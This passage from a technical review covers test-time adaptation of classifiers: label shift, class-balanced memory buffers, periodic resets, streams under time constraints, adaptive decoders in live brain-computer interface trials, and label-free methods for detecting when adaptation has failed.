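| None | 66.3 | 68.3 |
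| Riemannian alignment | 64.9 | 70.1 |
| Alignment with the SPDIM correction | 69.9 | 73.5 |

Alignment alone slightly reduced accuracy in patients, but the correction more than made up for the loss. With both, accuracy in patients was only 1.2 points higher than the 68.7 per cent scored by the best unadapted network in the study. Restricting the adaptation to one matrix was essential, because accuracy in patients fell to 42.5 per cent when the researchers let the same objective change all the network's weights.

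The imbalance in the motor imagery data had to be created by removing trials until the ratio of rare to common classes was 0.2. Across 34 people from four datasets, balanced accuracy for a new person was 60.0 per cent without adaptation, 66.4 with alignment and 68.5 with the correction. For a new session from a known person, the figures were 76.7, 76.0 and 77.5. Evidently, only the differences between people are large enough for the benefit of alignment to outweigh the class error.

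On a balanced stream the correct $\Phi$ is the identity matrix, so any departure from it that the method learns is an error. Li, Kawanabe and Kobler warn that noise and outliers sometimes push the correction in the wrong direction, which makes results more variable. SPDIM also needs the whole recording before it can start, so it suits scoring a night's sleep the next morning but not steering a wheelchair.

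In *Rectifying Geometric Misalignment*, Chu, Li and colleagues (2026) turned SPDIM into an online method called OSPDIM. It keeps the latest 32 trials in a buffer and takes five gradient steps on $\Phi$ after each new trial. They tested it on two datasets of two-class recordings, one from 9 people and one from 12, with class ratios from 0.1 to 0.4. OSPDIM beat an unadapted network at every ratio, and on the 9-person dataset it beat the standard online methods by more than 15 per cent. It performed worse than offline SPDIM.

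At a ratio of 0.1, a buffer of 32 holds about three trials of the rare class, so the method has little to learn from. Its accuracy at this ratio peaked at about 66 per cent and depended on the learning rate, because lower rates corrected too slowly and higher ones made $\Phi$ unstable. Chu and colleagues report that performance stayed stable without label shift, but give no figure.

The size of the benefit is uncertain for two reasons. The unadapted network has a different architecture, so the experiment doesn't show how OSPDIM's own network would perform without adaptation. The results for plain alignment also conflict with the earlier study. Chu and colleagues report substantial losses from it at all ratios, but Li, Kawanabe and Kobler had found that it raised accuracy from 61.1 to 71.5 per cent on the same 12 people at a ratio of 0.2.

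### Buffers balanced by predicted class

Image researchers had already tried to solve the problem by controlling which samples enter the buffer. Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *NOTE*, store 64 images with their predicted classes. While there is room, every new image goes in. Once the memory is full, the rule depends on which predicted class has the most images in it:

- If the new image belongs to a less common class, it replaces a random image of the most common class.
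- If it belongs to the most common class, it replaces a random image of that class with probability $m/n$, where $m$ is the number of such images in the memory and $n$ is the number seen so far.

If the memory holds 8 dog images and the method has seen 100 so far, a new dog image has an 8 per cent chance of being stored. This rule, called reservoir sampling, gives early and late dog images roughly the same chance of being in the memory. Every 64 images, the method updates its normalisation statistics from the memory and takes one step of entropy minimisation.

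NOTE also replaces batch normalisation with a layer that adjusts the stored statistics for each image, only where the image's statistics differ from them by more than four standard errors. The source networks in the experiments were trained with this layer, so a user can't get the same result by just adding a buffer to an existing network.

The table gives error rates on CIFAR10-C, the benchmark of small corrupted images, with the classes either in runs or shuffled.

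| Method | Classes in runs | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 42.3% | 42.3% |
| Statistics of each batch of 64 | 73.4% | 21.6% |
| Running average of batch statistics | 63.6% | 21.7% |
| NOTE | 21.1% | 20.1% |
| NOTE without the memory | not tested | 17.6% |

Ordinary batch-norm adaptation halves the error on a shuffled stream but greatly increases it when examples of the same class arrive one after another. NOTE works in both cases. On shuffled streams, its memory raises the error by 2.5 points here and by 2.2 points on average over three benchmarks, although the version without the memory also used a higher learning rate.

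Balancing the classes contributed little. On CIFAR10-C and CIFAR100-C, with samples of the same class arriving in runs, the average error was 39.5 per cent with the new layer alone. Adding a memory filled by plain reservoir sampling, which ignores the predictions, reduced it to 34.3 per cent, and using the class-balanced memory instead reduced it to 34.0. Nearly all the benefit of the memory therefore came from spreading the samples over time.

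Gong and colleagues also used streams with natural runs. On driving scenes with artificial rain, the error was 12.3 per cent without adaptation, 35.4 per cent with batch statistics and 10.9 per cent with NOTE. On movement data from people wearing accelerometers, the corresponding errors were 62.6, 68.6 and 51.0 per cent.

Spreading samples over time becomes a weakness when the domain changes, because the memory keeps images from domains that have passed. Yuan, Xie and Li (2023), in *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios*, therefore designed RoTTA, which prefers samples that are recent and confidently classified. Each stored image gets the score

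$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-A/64}}+\frac{U}{\log C},$$

where $A$ is its age, $U$ is the entropy of its prediction, $C$ is the number of classes and 64 is the size of the memory. High scores are bad. Each predicted class has an equal quota of places. A new image whose class has filled its quota competes with the stored images of that class. If its class is below quota but the memory is full, it competes with images from the most crowded class. In either case it replaces the image with the highest score, provided that its own score is lower.

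The age term rises only from 0.5 to 1, so an uncertain new image may fail to displace a confident old one. If a class stops appearing, its images stay as long as no class is over its quota. Yuan, Xie and Li acknowledge that outdated samples can remain because class balance has priority. They give old samples less weight when they train the network.

Their test runs through 15 corruptions without a reset, with the classes in runs throughout. The table shows average error rates.

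| Method | CIFAR10-C | CIFAR100-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.5% | 46.4% |
| Statistics of each batch | 75.2% | 52.9% |
| NOTE | 31.1% | 73.8% |
| RoTTA | 25.2% | 35.0% |

On CIFAR100-C, NOTE's error rose from 45.7 per cent on the first corruption to 98.2 on the last. RoTTA did not collapse in this way, but a version that replaced its cautious training procedure with plain entropy minimisation did. Without its memory, RoTTA's error was 47.1 per cent on CIFAR10-C and 46.3 on CIFAR100-C. Yuan and colleagues report that RoTTA also does well on shuffled streams, but they don't test it there without the memory, so we don't know how much the memory raises error on those streams, if at all.

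Both methods balance the buffer by the model's own predictions, so if the model mistakes many cats for dogs, the places reserved for dogs fill up with cats. In the example with class means at +1 and −1, suppose a large buffer holds equal numbers from each predicted class and its mean sets the cut-off for the next predictions. Even if the cut-off starts at 0, it drifts to about 0.67 and overall accuracy falls to 66 per cent, hardly better than the 62 per cent of an ordinary running mean. Balancing by true labels would keep the cut-off at 0. With class means at +3 and −3, the predictions are nearly always right and the balancing works.

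Later papers use the memory differently. *Generalized Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Continuous Dynamic Scenarios* (2023) warns that training on a small balanced memory introduces its own label shift, towards the classes the memory contains. Its method uses a larger memory with a first-in, first-out queue for each predicted class. *BP-TTA* (2026) instead starts with the incoming batch, drops surplus images of common classes and adds stored images of rare ones. This reduces the delay when domains change often, but it still relies on predicted classes.

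### Corruptions in mixed order

A buffer can also fail when the stream mixes domains. Suppose a feature is shifted by +2 in half the images and by −2 in the other half. The average shift is 0, so subtracting it corrects neither half. A larger sample doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the same average.

Schneider and colleagues tested adaptation on a shuffled mix of all the corruptions and severities in ImageNet-C. It lowered ResNet-50's error rate from 61.1 to 60.9 per cent, compared with a reduction of more than 11 points when each corruption came separately. Networks that don't depend on batch statistics did better on the shuffled images, with error rates of 57.3 per cent for group normalisation and 56.8 per cent for Fixup, a way of training without normalisation layers. However, they did clearly worse than the adapted batch-norm network when the corruption stayed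 the same.

### Long streams and resets

Small errors can build up over long periods in anything an adapting model carries forward. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built streams of 7.5 million images in which one corruption gradually changes into the next. They chose the severities to keep an unadapted ResNet-50 about equally accurate throughout, so any decline comes from the adaptation. The table shows average accuracy on the streams of medium difficulty.

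| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 17.3% |
| Statistics of each batch | 27.9% |
| *Tent* | 1.4% |
| ETA, which ignores uncertain and repetitive images | 1.1% |
| EATA, which also keeps weights near their source values | 35.4% |
| ETA with regular resets (RDumb) | 38.9% |

Batch-norm adaptation can't accumulate errors here because it computes new statistics for every batch of 64. Tent and ETA also update the network's weights, and they ended up scoring far below the unadapted network. EATA held up with ResNet-50 but not with a vision transformer, where it scored 38.5 per cent, compared with 42.0 for the unadapted network.

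RDumb returns the network to its source state every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images, and the network then has to adapt again. On single corruptions, ETA took about 12,500 images to reach its best accuracy, so RDumb spends up to a fifth of its time recovering. In separate tests, accuracy was 42.1 per cent with resets every 125 steps, 46.7 with resets every 1,000 and 46.4 with resets every 2,000. Resetting too often therefore lowers accuracy more than resetting somewhat too late.

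On a steady stream, resets protect the model against collapse, but it must recover its accuracy after each one. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) criticises the sharp drop in accuracy after every reset and the use of a fixed interval, which is unlikely to suit every stream. A model that adapts only its statistics loses much less from a reset, since a few dozen images restore most of the benefit.

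Newer methods try to avoid unnecessary resets. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets when the predictions indicate drift, and gained 2 to 3 points over fixed resets on nine streams of a million images each. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) reports that its method had lower errors on four datasets than a version of RoTTA with resets at any of the intervals tested.

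### Streams that do not wait

Most of these experiments hold back the next batch until the method has finished with the current one, whereas a camera keeps producing images while the method runs. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (Alfarra, Itani and colleagues, 2023) uses a stream with a constant speed that the unadapted network can just keep up with. If a method takes $k$ times as long per batch as that network, rounded up to a whole number, it can adapt only to every $k$-th batch. The most recently adapted model classifies the batches in between.

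The table gives average error rates on the most severe corruptions of ImageNet-C, where the unadapted network gets 82.0 per cent wrong.

| Method | Stream waits | Constant speed |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-norm adaptation with source statistics | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| SHOT | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| *Tent* | 57.3% | 61.6% |
| SAR, a more selective version of *Tent* | 56.2% | 63.4% |
| MEMO, which uses altered copies of each image | 76.3% | 81.9% |
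| DDA, which cleans images with a diffusion model | 64.4% | 82.0% |

Batch-norm adaptation adds almost no computation, so it loses no accuracy. *Tent* takes three times as long as the unadapted network, so it adapts to a third of the batches. DDA takes 810 times as long, so it finishes adapting to at most one of the 782 batches of 64 images in each corruption. SAR's lead over batch-norm adaptation shrinks from 10.5 points to 3.3. The text of an earlier version of the paper, *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation*, puts batch-norm adaptation ahead of SAR at constant speed, but its table has the same figures as above, with SAR ahead.

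*Tempora* (2026) points out that the test is still too lenient in assuming that a second copy of the model can classify the missed batches without using extra resources, since a small device may not be able to run both copies. The test is also too harsh on slight delays because it rounds up processing time, so a method that needs 101 milliseconds for a 100-millisecond slot misses half the batches, just like one that needs 200.

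## Trials in which people use an adapting decoder live

Replaying recorded data leaves out the user's reaction to the decoder. Someone who sees it make a mistake may try harder, repeat a command or change mental strategy, so the distribution the decoder must track depends partly on its own earlier outputs.

Suppose two commands produce signals averaging +1 and −1, with a standard deviation of 1, and the cut-off between them is at 0.5 when it should be at 0. The first command works in 69 per cent of attempts and the second in 93 per cent. If a user needs both equally often and repeats each until it works, 57 per cent of the attempts will be at the first. The signals then average 0.15, so a running mean moves the cut-off towards 0.15. In a replay with equally many trials of each command, it would move towards 0. The error still shrinks to zero in live use, but more slowly than in the replay.

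### Two learners

The user is also learning. Imagining a movement in a way that a decoder can recognise is a skill, and people acquire it by watching how the decoder responds. If the decoder changes at the same time, the user and the decoder are each adjusting to something that is itself changing. Suppose a cursor lands one unit too far left. The user could fix this by aiming one unit further right, or the decoder could shift its output one unit right. If both do so at once, the cursor lands one unit too far right.

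A running reference can also cancel the effect of what the user has learned. Suppose someone finds a strategy that strengthens a brain rhythm in every trial. With exponential weights at a rate of 0.1 per trial, the reference shifts by half of the change within seven trials, and the feedback fades even though the user is still doing the same thing. An equally weighted average over a long history would shift far more slowly. Re-centring removes only changes in the overall level, so if the user learns to make two commands more distinct from each other, that difference remains.

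In *Long-Term BCI Training of a Tetraplegic User*, Benaroch, Sadatnejad and colleagues (2021) let the reference adapt but kept the classifier's weights fixed. They worried that recalibrating the classifier every day would constantly change the user's feedback, and that a decoder that did all the adapting would make the user "lazy". They also note that researchers still disagree about whether adaptive decoders help or hinder the user's learning.

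### Generic re-centring with new users

*Transfer learning promotes acquisition of individual BCI skills* (2024), by Kumar and colleagues, reports the live trial closest to the replay studies. Wimpff and colleagues used its decoder as the benchmark in their replays. Kumar and colleagues trained the decoder on one expert's data and gave it to 18 healthy people who had never used a brain-computer interface. Over five online sessions, these people controlled a bar on a screen, with continuous feedback, and a car in a racing game, where they had to time the commands themselves.

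One group used generic re-centring (online Riemannian alignment), which estimates a running mean of the new user's covariance matrices without labels and uses it to give the user's data the same centre as the expert's. The other group used personally assisted re-centring, which also recalibrates the decoder's parameters with labelled data from the user.

Performance improved in both tasks, and the two groups did about equally well. At first, the brain signals participants used for control resembled the expert's, but they became more individual with practice and differed between the bar and the game. The trial shows that people can start without a calibration session and develop their own control signals while the reference keeps moving.

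The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from re-centring, because both groups had it. The groups were also small, so their similar results don't mean that the labels were useless. If the groups were equal, each had nine people. If accuracy also varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 points, the groups would have to differ by about 14 points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

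Calibration data from beginners may be too poor to add much. *On Transfer Learning for Naive Brain Computer Interface Users*, by Liu, Kumar and colleagues, replayed recordings from 18 beginners and found that decoders trained on other people did no worse than those trained on the user's own calibration session. But all of them did badly. The best personal decoder had a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.19, and its counterpart trained on other people had 0.18. With two equally common classes, both correspond to an accuracy of about 59 per cent.

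### A tetraplegic user and a running reference

Benaroch and colleagues trained a 32-year-old man with a complete spinal cord injury at the neck for the 2019 Cybathlon series, in which people with severe paralysis use brain signals to race virtual cars. He had 20 sessions in about three months, mostly at home. In the final phase he used four mental tasks: imagining boxing with the left hand, imagining boxing with the right hand, mental subtraction, and rest.

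In sessions 12 and 13, the decoder used a classifier trained on earlier days, without adaptation, and accuracy varied widely. From session 14, the team added two steps. They first whitened each session with the mean covariance of two minutes of rest, recorded at the start. They then kept a running Riemannian mean, which each new matrix $C_{i+1}$ updated by

$$\bar C_{i+1}=\bar C_i^{1/2}\left(\bar C_i^{-1/2}\,C_{i+1}\,\bar C_i^{-1/2}\right)^{1/(i+1)}\bar C_i^{1/2}.$$

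The exponent $1/(i+1)$ makes the reference an equally weighted average of the whole history, taken on a log scale. The average starts at the mean of the training data, but that mean has at most the weight of one window. With eight overlapping windows a second, the user's own signals make up almost nine tenths of the reference after one second, whatever he is imagining. After a four-minute race, each new window has only about 1/1,900 of the weight.

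The resting baseline probably contributed little to this running estimate. With one channel it cancels out, because subtracting it from every window also subtracts it from their average. With several channels it leaves only a rotation. The baseline could still have helped align the training sessions before the team trained the classifier on them.

Accuracy in the first session with four tasks was between 25 and 37.5 per cent, where guessing gives 25 per cent, and it rose to 67.8 per cent in the last run. Benaroch and colleagues found no learning trend before they introduced adaptation (a correlation of 0.18 between accuracy and run number) and a clear one afterwards (0.68). They suggest that adaptation helped the user learn by making the feedback more stable.

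The correlations' p-values imply only about six runs before the change and twelve after it. With six runs, a correlation would have to exceed 0.81 to be significant, and the difference between 0.18 and 0.68 could easily be due to chance. Average accuracy was higher with adaptation, but not significantly (p = 0.07), and by then the participant had also had more practice.

His brain patterns for the four tasks moved closer to the patterns in the classifier's training data, at least in one of the three frequency bands tested (p = 0.05), but they did not become measurably more distinct from one another. If this result holds up, he was learning to produce patterns like those the decoder was trained on, which is easier when the decoder's weights stay fixed.

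The improvement did not carry over to the game. Race times got shorter within at least four of the seven sessions with the game, but not from one session to the next. At the competition he did not finish within the four-minute limit and came fifth out of six. Technical faults in the first races forced competitors to race four qualifiers instead of two, and the team had to replace an electrode on stage.

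Benaroch and colleagues think the main problem was training the classifier on the bar task. The game had more complex visuals, slowed the car after wrong commands, and gave feedback only when a command went through, which required the decoder to choose the same mental task in eight windows in a row.

The running mean could have added to these difficulties. A driver who struggles with one command spends longer on that stretch of track, so signals for that command make up more of the average. Replacing the electrode could also have caused problems, because an average without a buffer adjusts slowly to a sudden change unless someone restarts it.

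### Few recalibrations over many months

The winner of the same competition, a 30-year-old man with a hereditary nerve disease, used a decoder that mostly stayed fixed. Tortora, Beraldo and colleagues (2022) describe his preparation in *Neural correlates of user learning during long-term BCI training*. He used only two mental tasks, imagining movements of both hands or both feet, and produced a third command by sending the two corresponding commands in quick succession.

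His team first trained the decoder in May 2019 and recalibrated it four times by 9 July, using labelled trials. They recalibrated only when at least two of three conditions were met: the most informative electrodes or frequencies had changed, accuracy had fallen below 75 per cent, or he reported difficulty. Each new decoder kept the old features where possible to avoid abrupt changes.

After winning in September 2019, he stopped training for a year. He then resumed with the old decoder and mostly practised the game. The next recalibration came on 27 October 2020, more than fifteen months after the previous one, and he won again. By then he had completed 113 practice races, compared with the 30 that Benaroch and colleagues report for their user.

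The two men differed in disability, mental tasks and practice, so comparing their results is not a fair test of fixed against adaptive decoders. But the second case shows that some users can keep control for months without continuous re-estimation. Tortora and colleagues attribute his success to mutual learning, in which the decoder changes occasionally and the user has time to adjust between changes.

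A third team, Hehenberger and colleagues (2021), did adapt its normalisation continuously and without labels. It followed a Cybathlon competitor through 26 game sessions over 14 months. Average race time fell from 255 to 225 seconds, and accuracy with four commands rose from 46 to 53 per cent. Continuous adaptation therefore doesn't prevent gradual learning, but without a comparison condition we can't tell whether the adaptation helped.

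A trial of an implant on the surface of the brain provides evidence that changing the decoder less can help. According to Neuroscience News' *First 'Plug and Play' Brain Prosthesis Demoed in Paralyzed Person*, researchers first reset a paralysed man's cursor decoder every day, as was standard practice. They later achieved stable control without extensive daily retraining. Physics World reports that they credited this to the implant's stable signals and the brain's plasticity.

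### A live stream with one class

Re-centring probably made control worse in *Real-Time Decoding of Movement Onset and Offset for Brain-Controlled Rehabilitation Exoskeleton* (Mitra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a trial in which eight healthy people wore a robotic arm support. Participants imagined moving the right arm to start the robot, kept imagining it while the robot moved, and then imagined stopping. One decoder distinguished rest from starting, and another distinguished continuing from stopping.

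Each person completed 120 calibration trials and then 160 live trials over two sessions. The start command worked in 58 per cent of trials in the first live session and 65 per cent in the second. When the robot had started, the stop command worked in 66 per cent of trials in the first session and 63 per cent in the second.

The team used the same kind of running Riemannian mean as in the 2024 trial. But every live trial required the start command, so the start decoder's reference came almost entirely from attempts to start, whereas its calibration data had included rest. This made attempts to start look more like rest, the same class error as in the tests on unbalanced streams. The protocol unintentionally caused the same problem in the stop decoder.

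Mitra and colleagues then replayed the live recordings with a different reference, which uses only the moments before each trial when the person looks at a fixed point, so it doesn't depend on which commands follow. The method needs at least eight such samples per run and discards the most extreme fifth of them. It gives each new run a weight of 0.3, so after the four runs of a new day, 24 per cent of the weight is still on earlier days.

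The area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance level, rose from 0.55 to 0.87 for starting and from 0.62 to 0.83 for stopping. A constant error in a single channel's reference shifts all the scores equally, so it wouldn't affect this measure. The running mean must therefore have done more than move the cut-off, for example by changing during a run or distorting the relations between channels.

The size of the gain is uncertain. Mitra and colleagues chose the settings by a grid search, apparently on the same recordings, and no one has yet used the new reference live. Mitra and colleagues also give no figure for the decoder without re-centring, although the typical scores of the two classes were furthest apart in that condition by their own measure. The new reference undid only about a quarter of the loss for starting and a fifth for stopping.

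### Implanted interfaces that recalibrate without labels

Electrodes inside the brain record the firing of small groups of neurons. In *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied a paralysed man, T5, who moved a cursor with signals from 192 implanted electrodes. They measured two kinds of change across 73 sessions in five years. One was in the average firing rates, which can shift within minutes. If this shift went uncorrected for one or two weeks, it typically added a constant drift to the cursor about 80 per cent as strong as the user's maximum effort.

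Re-estimating the means removes that drift, but it can't correct the second change, which was in the direction of movement each electrode responds to. The angle between decoders fitted to different data was 41 degrees within a session and 71 degrees after one or two weeks. In one example, a decoder with updated means still had no predictive value, while one with retrained weights explained about half of the variance.

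The team's method retrains the decoder's weights by guessing where the user wanted to go. A cursor that moves steadily towards one corner is probably heading for something there. The method uses a hidden Markov model, which infers a sequence of unseen states from noisy observations, to find the most probable targets from the cursor's positions and velocities. It then trains the decoder on these targets as if they were labels, giving more weight to the confident guesses.

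T5 used three decoders in alternating blocks on six days over a 28-day period. One used target inference. Another kept its weights fixed and corrected only the means. The third, subspace alignment, identified the few combinations of electrodes that carry most of the movement signal and rotated them to match those of the first day. Target inference consistently performed best.

The largest change in his signals came on day 12, when subspace alignment did no better than the fixed decoder. On day 14, the fixed decoder needed 6.8 seconds per target, but by day 28 it needed only 3.6, presumably because his brain activity had drifted back to something like its earlier state.

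Wilson and colleagues simulated longer use, with 400 seconds of data a day. After 60 days, a decoder that adapted only its speed took 9.6 seconds per target. Daily target inference took 1.5 seconds, about the same as daily retraining with true labels. In 30-day simulations, it still worked well with only 80 seconds of data a day. Subspace alignment from each day to the next took about twice as long per target as retraining with labels, and made the cursor uncontrollable in some sessions.

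Errors build up in such a chain because each link starts from the last one. If each daily rotation has an independent error of about 5 degrees, the combined error after 28 days is about $5\sqrt{28}$, or 26 degrees. More data per day makes new errors smaller but can't remove earlier ones. Reference means don't have this problem if the decoder re-estimates them in each session.

*Virtual typing by people with tetraplegia using a self-calibrating intracortical brain-computer interface* combined both kinds of adaptation in an earlier system. It tracked signal statistics while users paused, corrected the cursor's drift during use, and retrained the decoder on the targets users had selected. People typed at their own pace for hours to days without losing control. Like the fixation reference of Mitra and colleagues, statistics from pauses don't depend on which commands the user needs.

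### Where live results differ from replay

For T5, replaying recorded data gave the wrong ranking of methods. Wilson and colleagues trained decoders on one recorded session and tested them on a later one, using 239 pairs of sessions. Target inference and subspace alignment both reached around 90 per cent of the performance of retraining with labels, compared with 78 per cent for correcting the means alone. But target inference was clearly better than subspace alignment in live use.

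The user's corrections probably explain the difference. When a poor decoder sends the cursor the wrong way, a live user steers it back, and the corrected path reveals the intended target. A recording made with another decoder contains no such corrections. The advantage disappears if control is so poor that the user never reaches anything, so target inference needs a decoder that at least partly works.

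Other offline results did hold in live use. In *Towards Zero Training for Brain-Computer Interfacing* (2008), decoders built from a person's past sessions worked live almost as well as newly calibrated ones, as earlier offline analysis had predicted. The 2024 trial is also consistent with replays in which an online reference let new people start without calibration. However, none of these live EEG trials compared a running reference with no re-centring, so the gains of several points reported in replay studies have not been tested live.

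Such a test would need roughly 1,300 trials with each decoder to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point gain at an accuracy of about 70 per cent, even if nothing else varied. Eighteen people could provide these in two runs of 40 trials with each decoder, if the gain were the same for everyone. But alternating between decoders makes it harder to learn either of them, and Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that it may have put subspace alignment at a disadvantage. Giving each person only one decoder avoids this, but would take about 140 people per group if the standard deviation between people were 15 points.

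## Detecting failed adaptation without labels

An adapting model can get worse during use without anyone noticing, because there are no labels to measure its error rate against. As the replaced-sensor example showed, identical unlabelled inputs can come from a shift that re-normalising corrects or from one where it does harm. The adapted model's outputs are then identical in both cases, so a monitor that uses only inputs and outputs can't distinguish success from failure. Every label-free monitor therefore depends on an assumption about how its signal relates to errors.

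### Distance between source and target statistics

The Wasserstein distance could serve as a warning signal, since Schneider and colleagues found that it was roughly linked to classification error both in unadapted networks and in those with fully adapted batch-norm statistics. A straight line fitted to one type of corruption predicted accuracy on that type to within 1 or 2 percentage points, but a line fitted to a related corruption was off by 5 to 15 points. Full adaptation raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 11.5 points, so an error near the top of that range could hide the whole benefit.

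The more accurate version requires labelled examples of the same corruption, which an operator rarely has. Each distance was also estimated from all the images with a given corruption and severity, and small samples inflate the estimate. For a normally distributed feature that has not shifted, $n$ independent samples give an expected squared distance of about $1.5\,\sigma^2/n$. With 32 samples, that is as large as the squared distance caused by a real shift of 0.22 standard deviations in the mean.

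The distance also measures the shift that adaptation is supposed to correct, not whether the correction worked. For example, entropy minimisation can ruin a network's later layers without changing its input statistics.

### Betting that the stream has changed

A sequential test examines data as they arrive and can raise an alarm at any time. An ordinary significance test repeated after every sample will almost certainly give a false alarm on a long enough stream. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) avoids this problem by treating the test as a series of bets with toy money.

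They first record the entropy of the unadapted model's predictions on unlabelled source images. For each new image, they compute $u$, the share of source images with an entropy no higher than the new one's. If nothing has changed, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5. The bettor starts with a wealth of $S_0=1$ and updates it after every image:

$$S_j=S_{j-1}\,\bigl(1+\epsilon_j\,(u_j-0.5)\bigr).$$

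The stake $\epsilon_j$ lies between −2 and 2 and must be chosen before $u_j$ is known. A positive stake is a bet that the model has become less certain. Without a shift, the expected wealth after each bet equals the wealth before it, whatever the stake. By Ville's inequality, the probability that wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. An alarm set at a wealth of 100 therefore has at most a 1 per cent chance of going off falsely, however long the stream is.

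Smaller changes take longer to detect. If $u$ averages 0.7 and the stake stays at 1, wealth grows by at most 20 per cent per image in the long run, so it takes 26 images or more to reach 100. If $u$ averages only 0.52, reaching 100 takes about 1,900 images even with the best constant stake. On ImageNet-C with the mildest change in brightness, the wealth of a bettor watching an unadapted ResNet-50 eventually reached $10^{200}$, while on unshifted images it stayed below 1.

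Overlapping EEG windows would break the guarantee, which requires $u$ to average 0.5 whatever the earlier values were. The windows share so much data that a high value usually follows another high value, and a bettor's wealth could grow large without any shift. Using one sample per trial would remove most of this problem.

An alarm shows that the entropies have changed, but the model may not be making more mistakes. Bar and colleagues acknowledge that a change in class frequencies could also trigger one. Once adaptation begins, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the model is still accurate, because their method trains the model to produce entropies like those on the source data, which stops the bettor from winning. This training raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy on the most severe corruptions from 31.4 to 38.9 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on images with artificial snow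 from 40.3 to 21.6 per cent.

### Monitoring the error rate

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) presents a more direct test for errors. The alarm is meant to go off when the adapting model's average error rate since the start of the stream exceeds the original model's error rate on source data by more than a chosen tolerance.

In place of labels, the method flags every prediction whose confidence is below a threshold. Let $F$ be the share of predictions it flags, $a$ the share it flags although they are correct, and $m$ the share of errors it fails to flag. The error rate is then exactly

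$$E=F-a+m.$$

Only $F$ is known during use, but labelled source data give $a_0$, the share of source predictions that are flagged but correct. In place of the missing labels, we assume that $a\le a_0+m$, which implies that the error rate is at least $F-a_0$.

Suppose that $a_0$ is 10 per cent and the method flags 60 per cent of the stream, so the bound puts the error rate at 50 per cent or more. If 15 per cent of all predictions are flagged but correct and 10 per cent are wrong but not flagged, the true error rate is 55 per cent and the bound holds. If those shares are 30 and 5 per cent, the true error rate is 35 per cent and the bound is wrong.

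To allow for chance, the test uses a lower limit on $F-a_0$ that holds at all times with high probability, and an upper limit on the source error rate. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than the tolerance, which was 5 percentage points in most of the experiments. With Schirmer and colleagues' settings, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 20 per cent if the assumption holds and the samples are independent.

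That guarantee doesn't cover missed failures. An overconfident model could be wrong half the time while hardly any of its predictions are flagged. The assumption would still hold, because $m$ would be large, but the bound would be too low to trigger the alarm. Schirmer and colleagues therefore run each updated model on 1,000 labelled source images and choose a new confidence threshold that best separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In one test they set *Tent*'s learning rate too high, which made it collapse and put every image in the same class. The monitor detected the collapse shortly afterwards. A collapsed model also gets most source images wrong, so the new threshold flags most of its predictions.

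On ImageNet-C images with the most severe noise, the alarm went off within 25 batches of 32 images for all the adaptation methods in the main comparison. It also detected a failure on school portraits taken in later decades than the training photographs. It did not go off on unshifted images, or on later satellite images, where the error rate rose but remained within the tolerance. Using 100 labelled source images instead of 1,000 delayed the alarm slightly on a gradual shift, and otherwise the alarm was about as fast.

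These delays are for failures that begin early in the stream. The test averages over the whole history, so it has the same weakness as an unbuffered running mean. Suppose a model performs at its source level for 900 batches and its error rate then jumps by 50 points. Even without any allowance for chance, its average error rate exceeds the 5-point tolerance only after another 100 batches.

The alarm missed severe failures in methods that adapt only a network's last layer, such as T3A, because confidence no longer separated right from wrong answers. Measuring each image's distance from the nearest class average worked better. Without labels from the target domain, an operator can't tell which signal will work.

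An alarm can go off even when adaptation is helping, because the test compares the adapted model on the target domain with the original model on the source domain, not with the original model on the target domain. In experiments by Bar and colleagues, a vision transformer classified 84.5 per cent of clean images correctly but only 49.7 per cent of those with severe noise. *Tent* raised accuracy on the noisy images to 57.7 per cent. Monitoring would correctly detect a large loss of accuracy, but switching off adaptation would increase that loss.

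### Confidence after adaptation

Average confidence is the simplest label-free estimate of accuracy, but entropy minimisation raises confidence directly. On unshifted ImageNet images, Bar and colleagues found that *Tent* lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy only from 80.0 to 79.6 per cent but raised its calibration error from 0.024 to 0.089. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports that *Tent* tripled the calibration error on noisy CIFAR-10-C images, and that the error grew steadily even though the domain stayed the same. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) reports that adapting the text prompts of vision-language models by entropy minimisation made both correct and incorrect predictions more confident.

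Replacing only the normalisation statistics doesn't reward confidence in this way. In tests by Nado and colleagues, it made ResNet-50 slightly less confident on corrupted images.

Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2024), in *AETTA*, estimate accuracy from the stability of the predictions instead. They run the adapted model ten more times on each batch, each time with random parts of its internal features switched off, a technique called dropout. The share of predictions that change is the first estimate of the error rate. A collapsed model almost always agrees with itself, so they multiply this share by

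$$\left(\frac{H(\bar p)}{\log C}\right)^{-3},$$

where $\bar p$ is the average predicted distribution over the batch and these extra runs, $H$ is the entropy and $C$ is the number of classes. If the predictions cover all classes equally, the factor is 1. If they cover only 10 of 100 classes, it is 8.

The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between each batch's estimated and true accuracy on a stream of 15 successive CIFAR-100-C corruptions. *Tent* and EATA failed on this stream, while SAR improved the model.

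| Adaptation method | Average confidence | *AETTA* |
|---|---|---|
| *Tent* | 58.3 | 5.9 |
| EATA | 76.6 | 4.2 |
| SAR | 24.1 | 6.7 |

Confidence was least reliable in the two cases where the operator most needed a warning. *AETTA*'s estimates were much closer to the true accuracy, though on ImageNet-C they were off by about 9 points on average and by 19 with one adaptation method.

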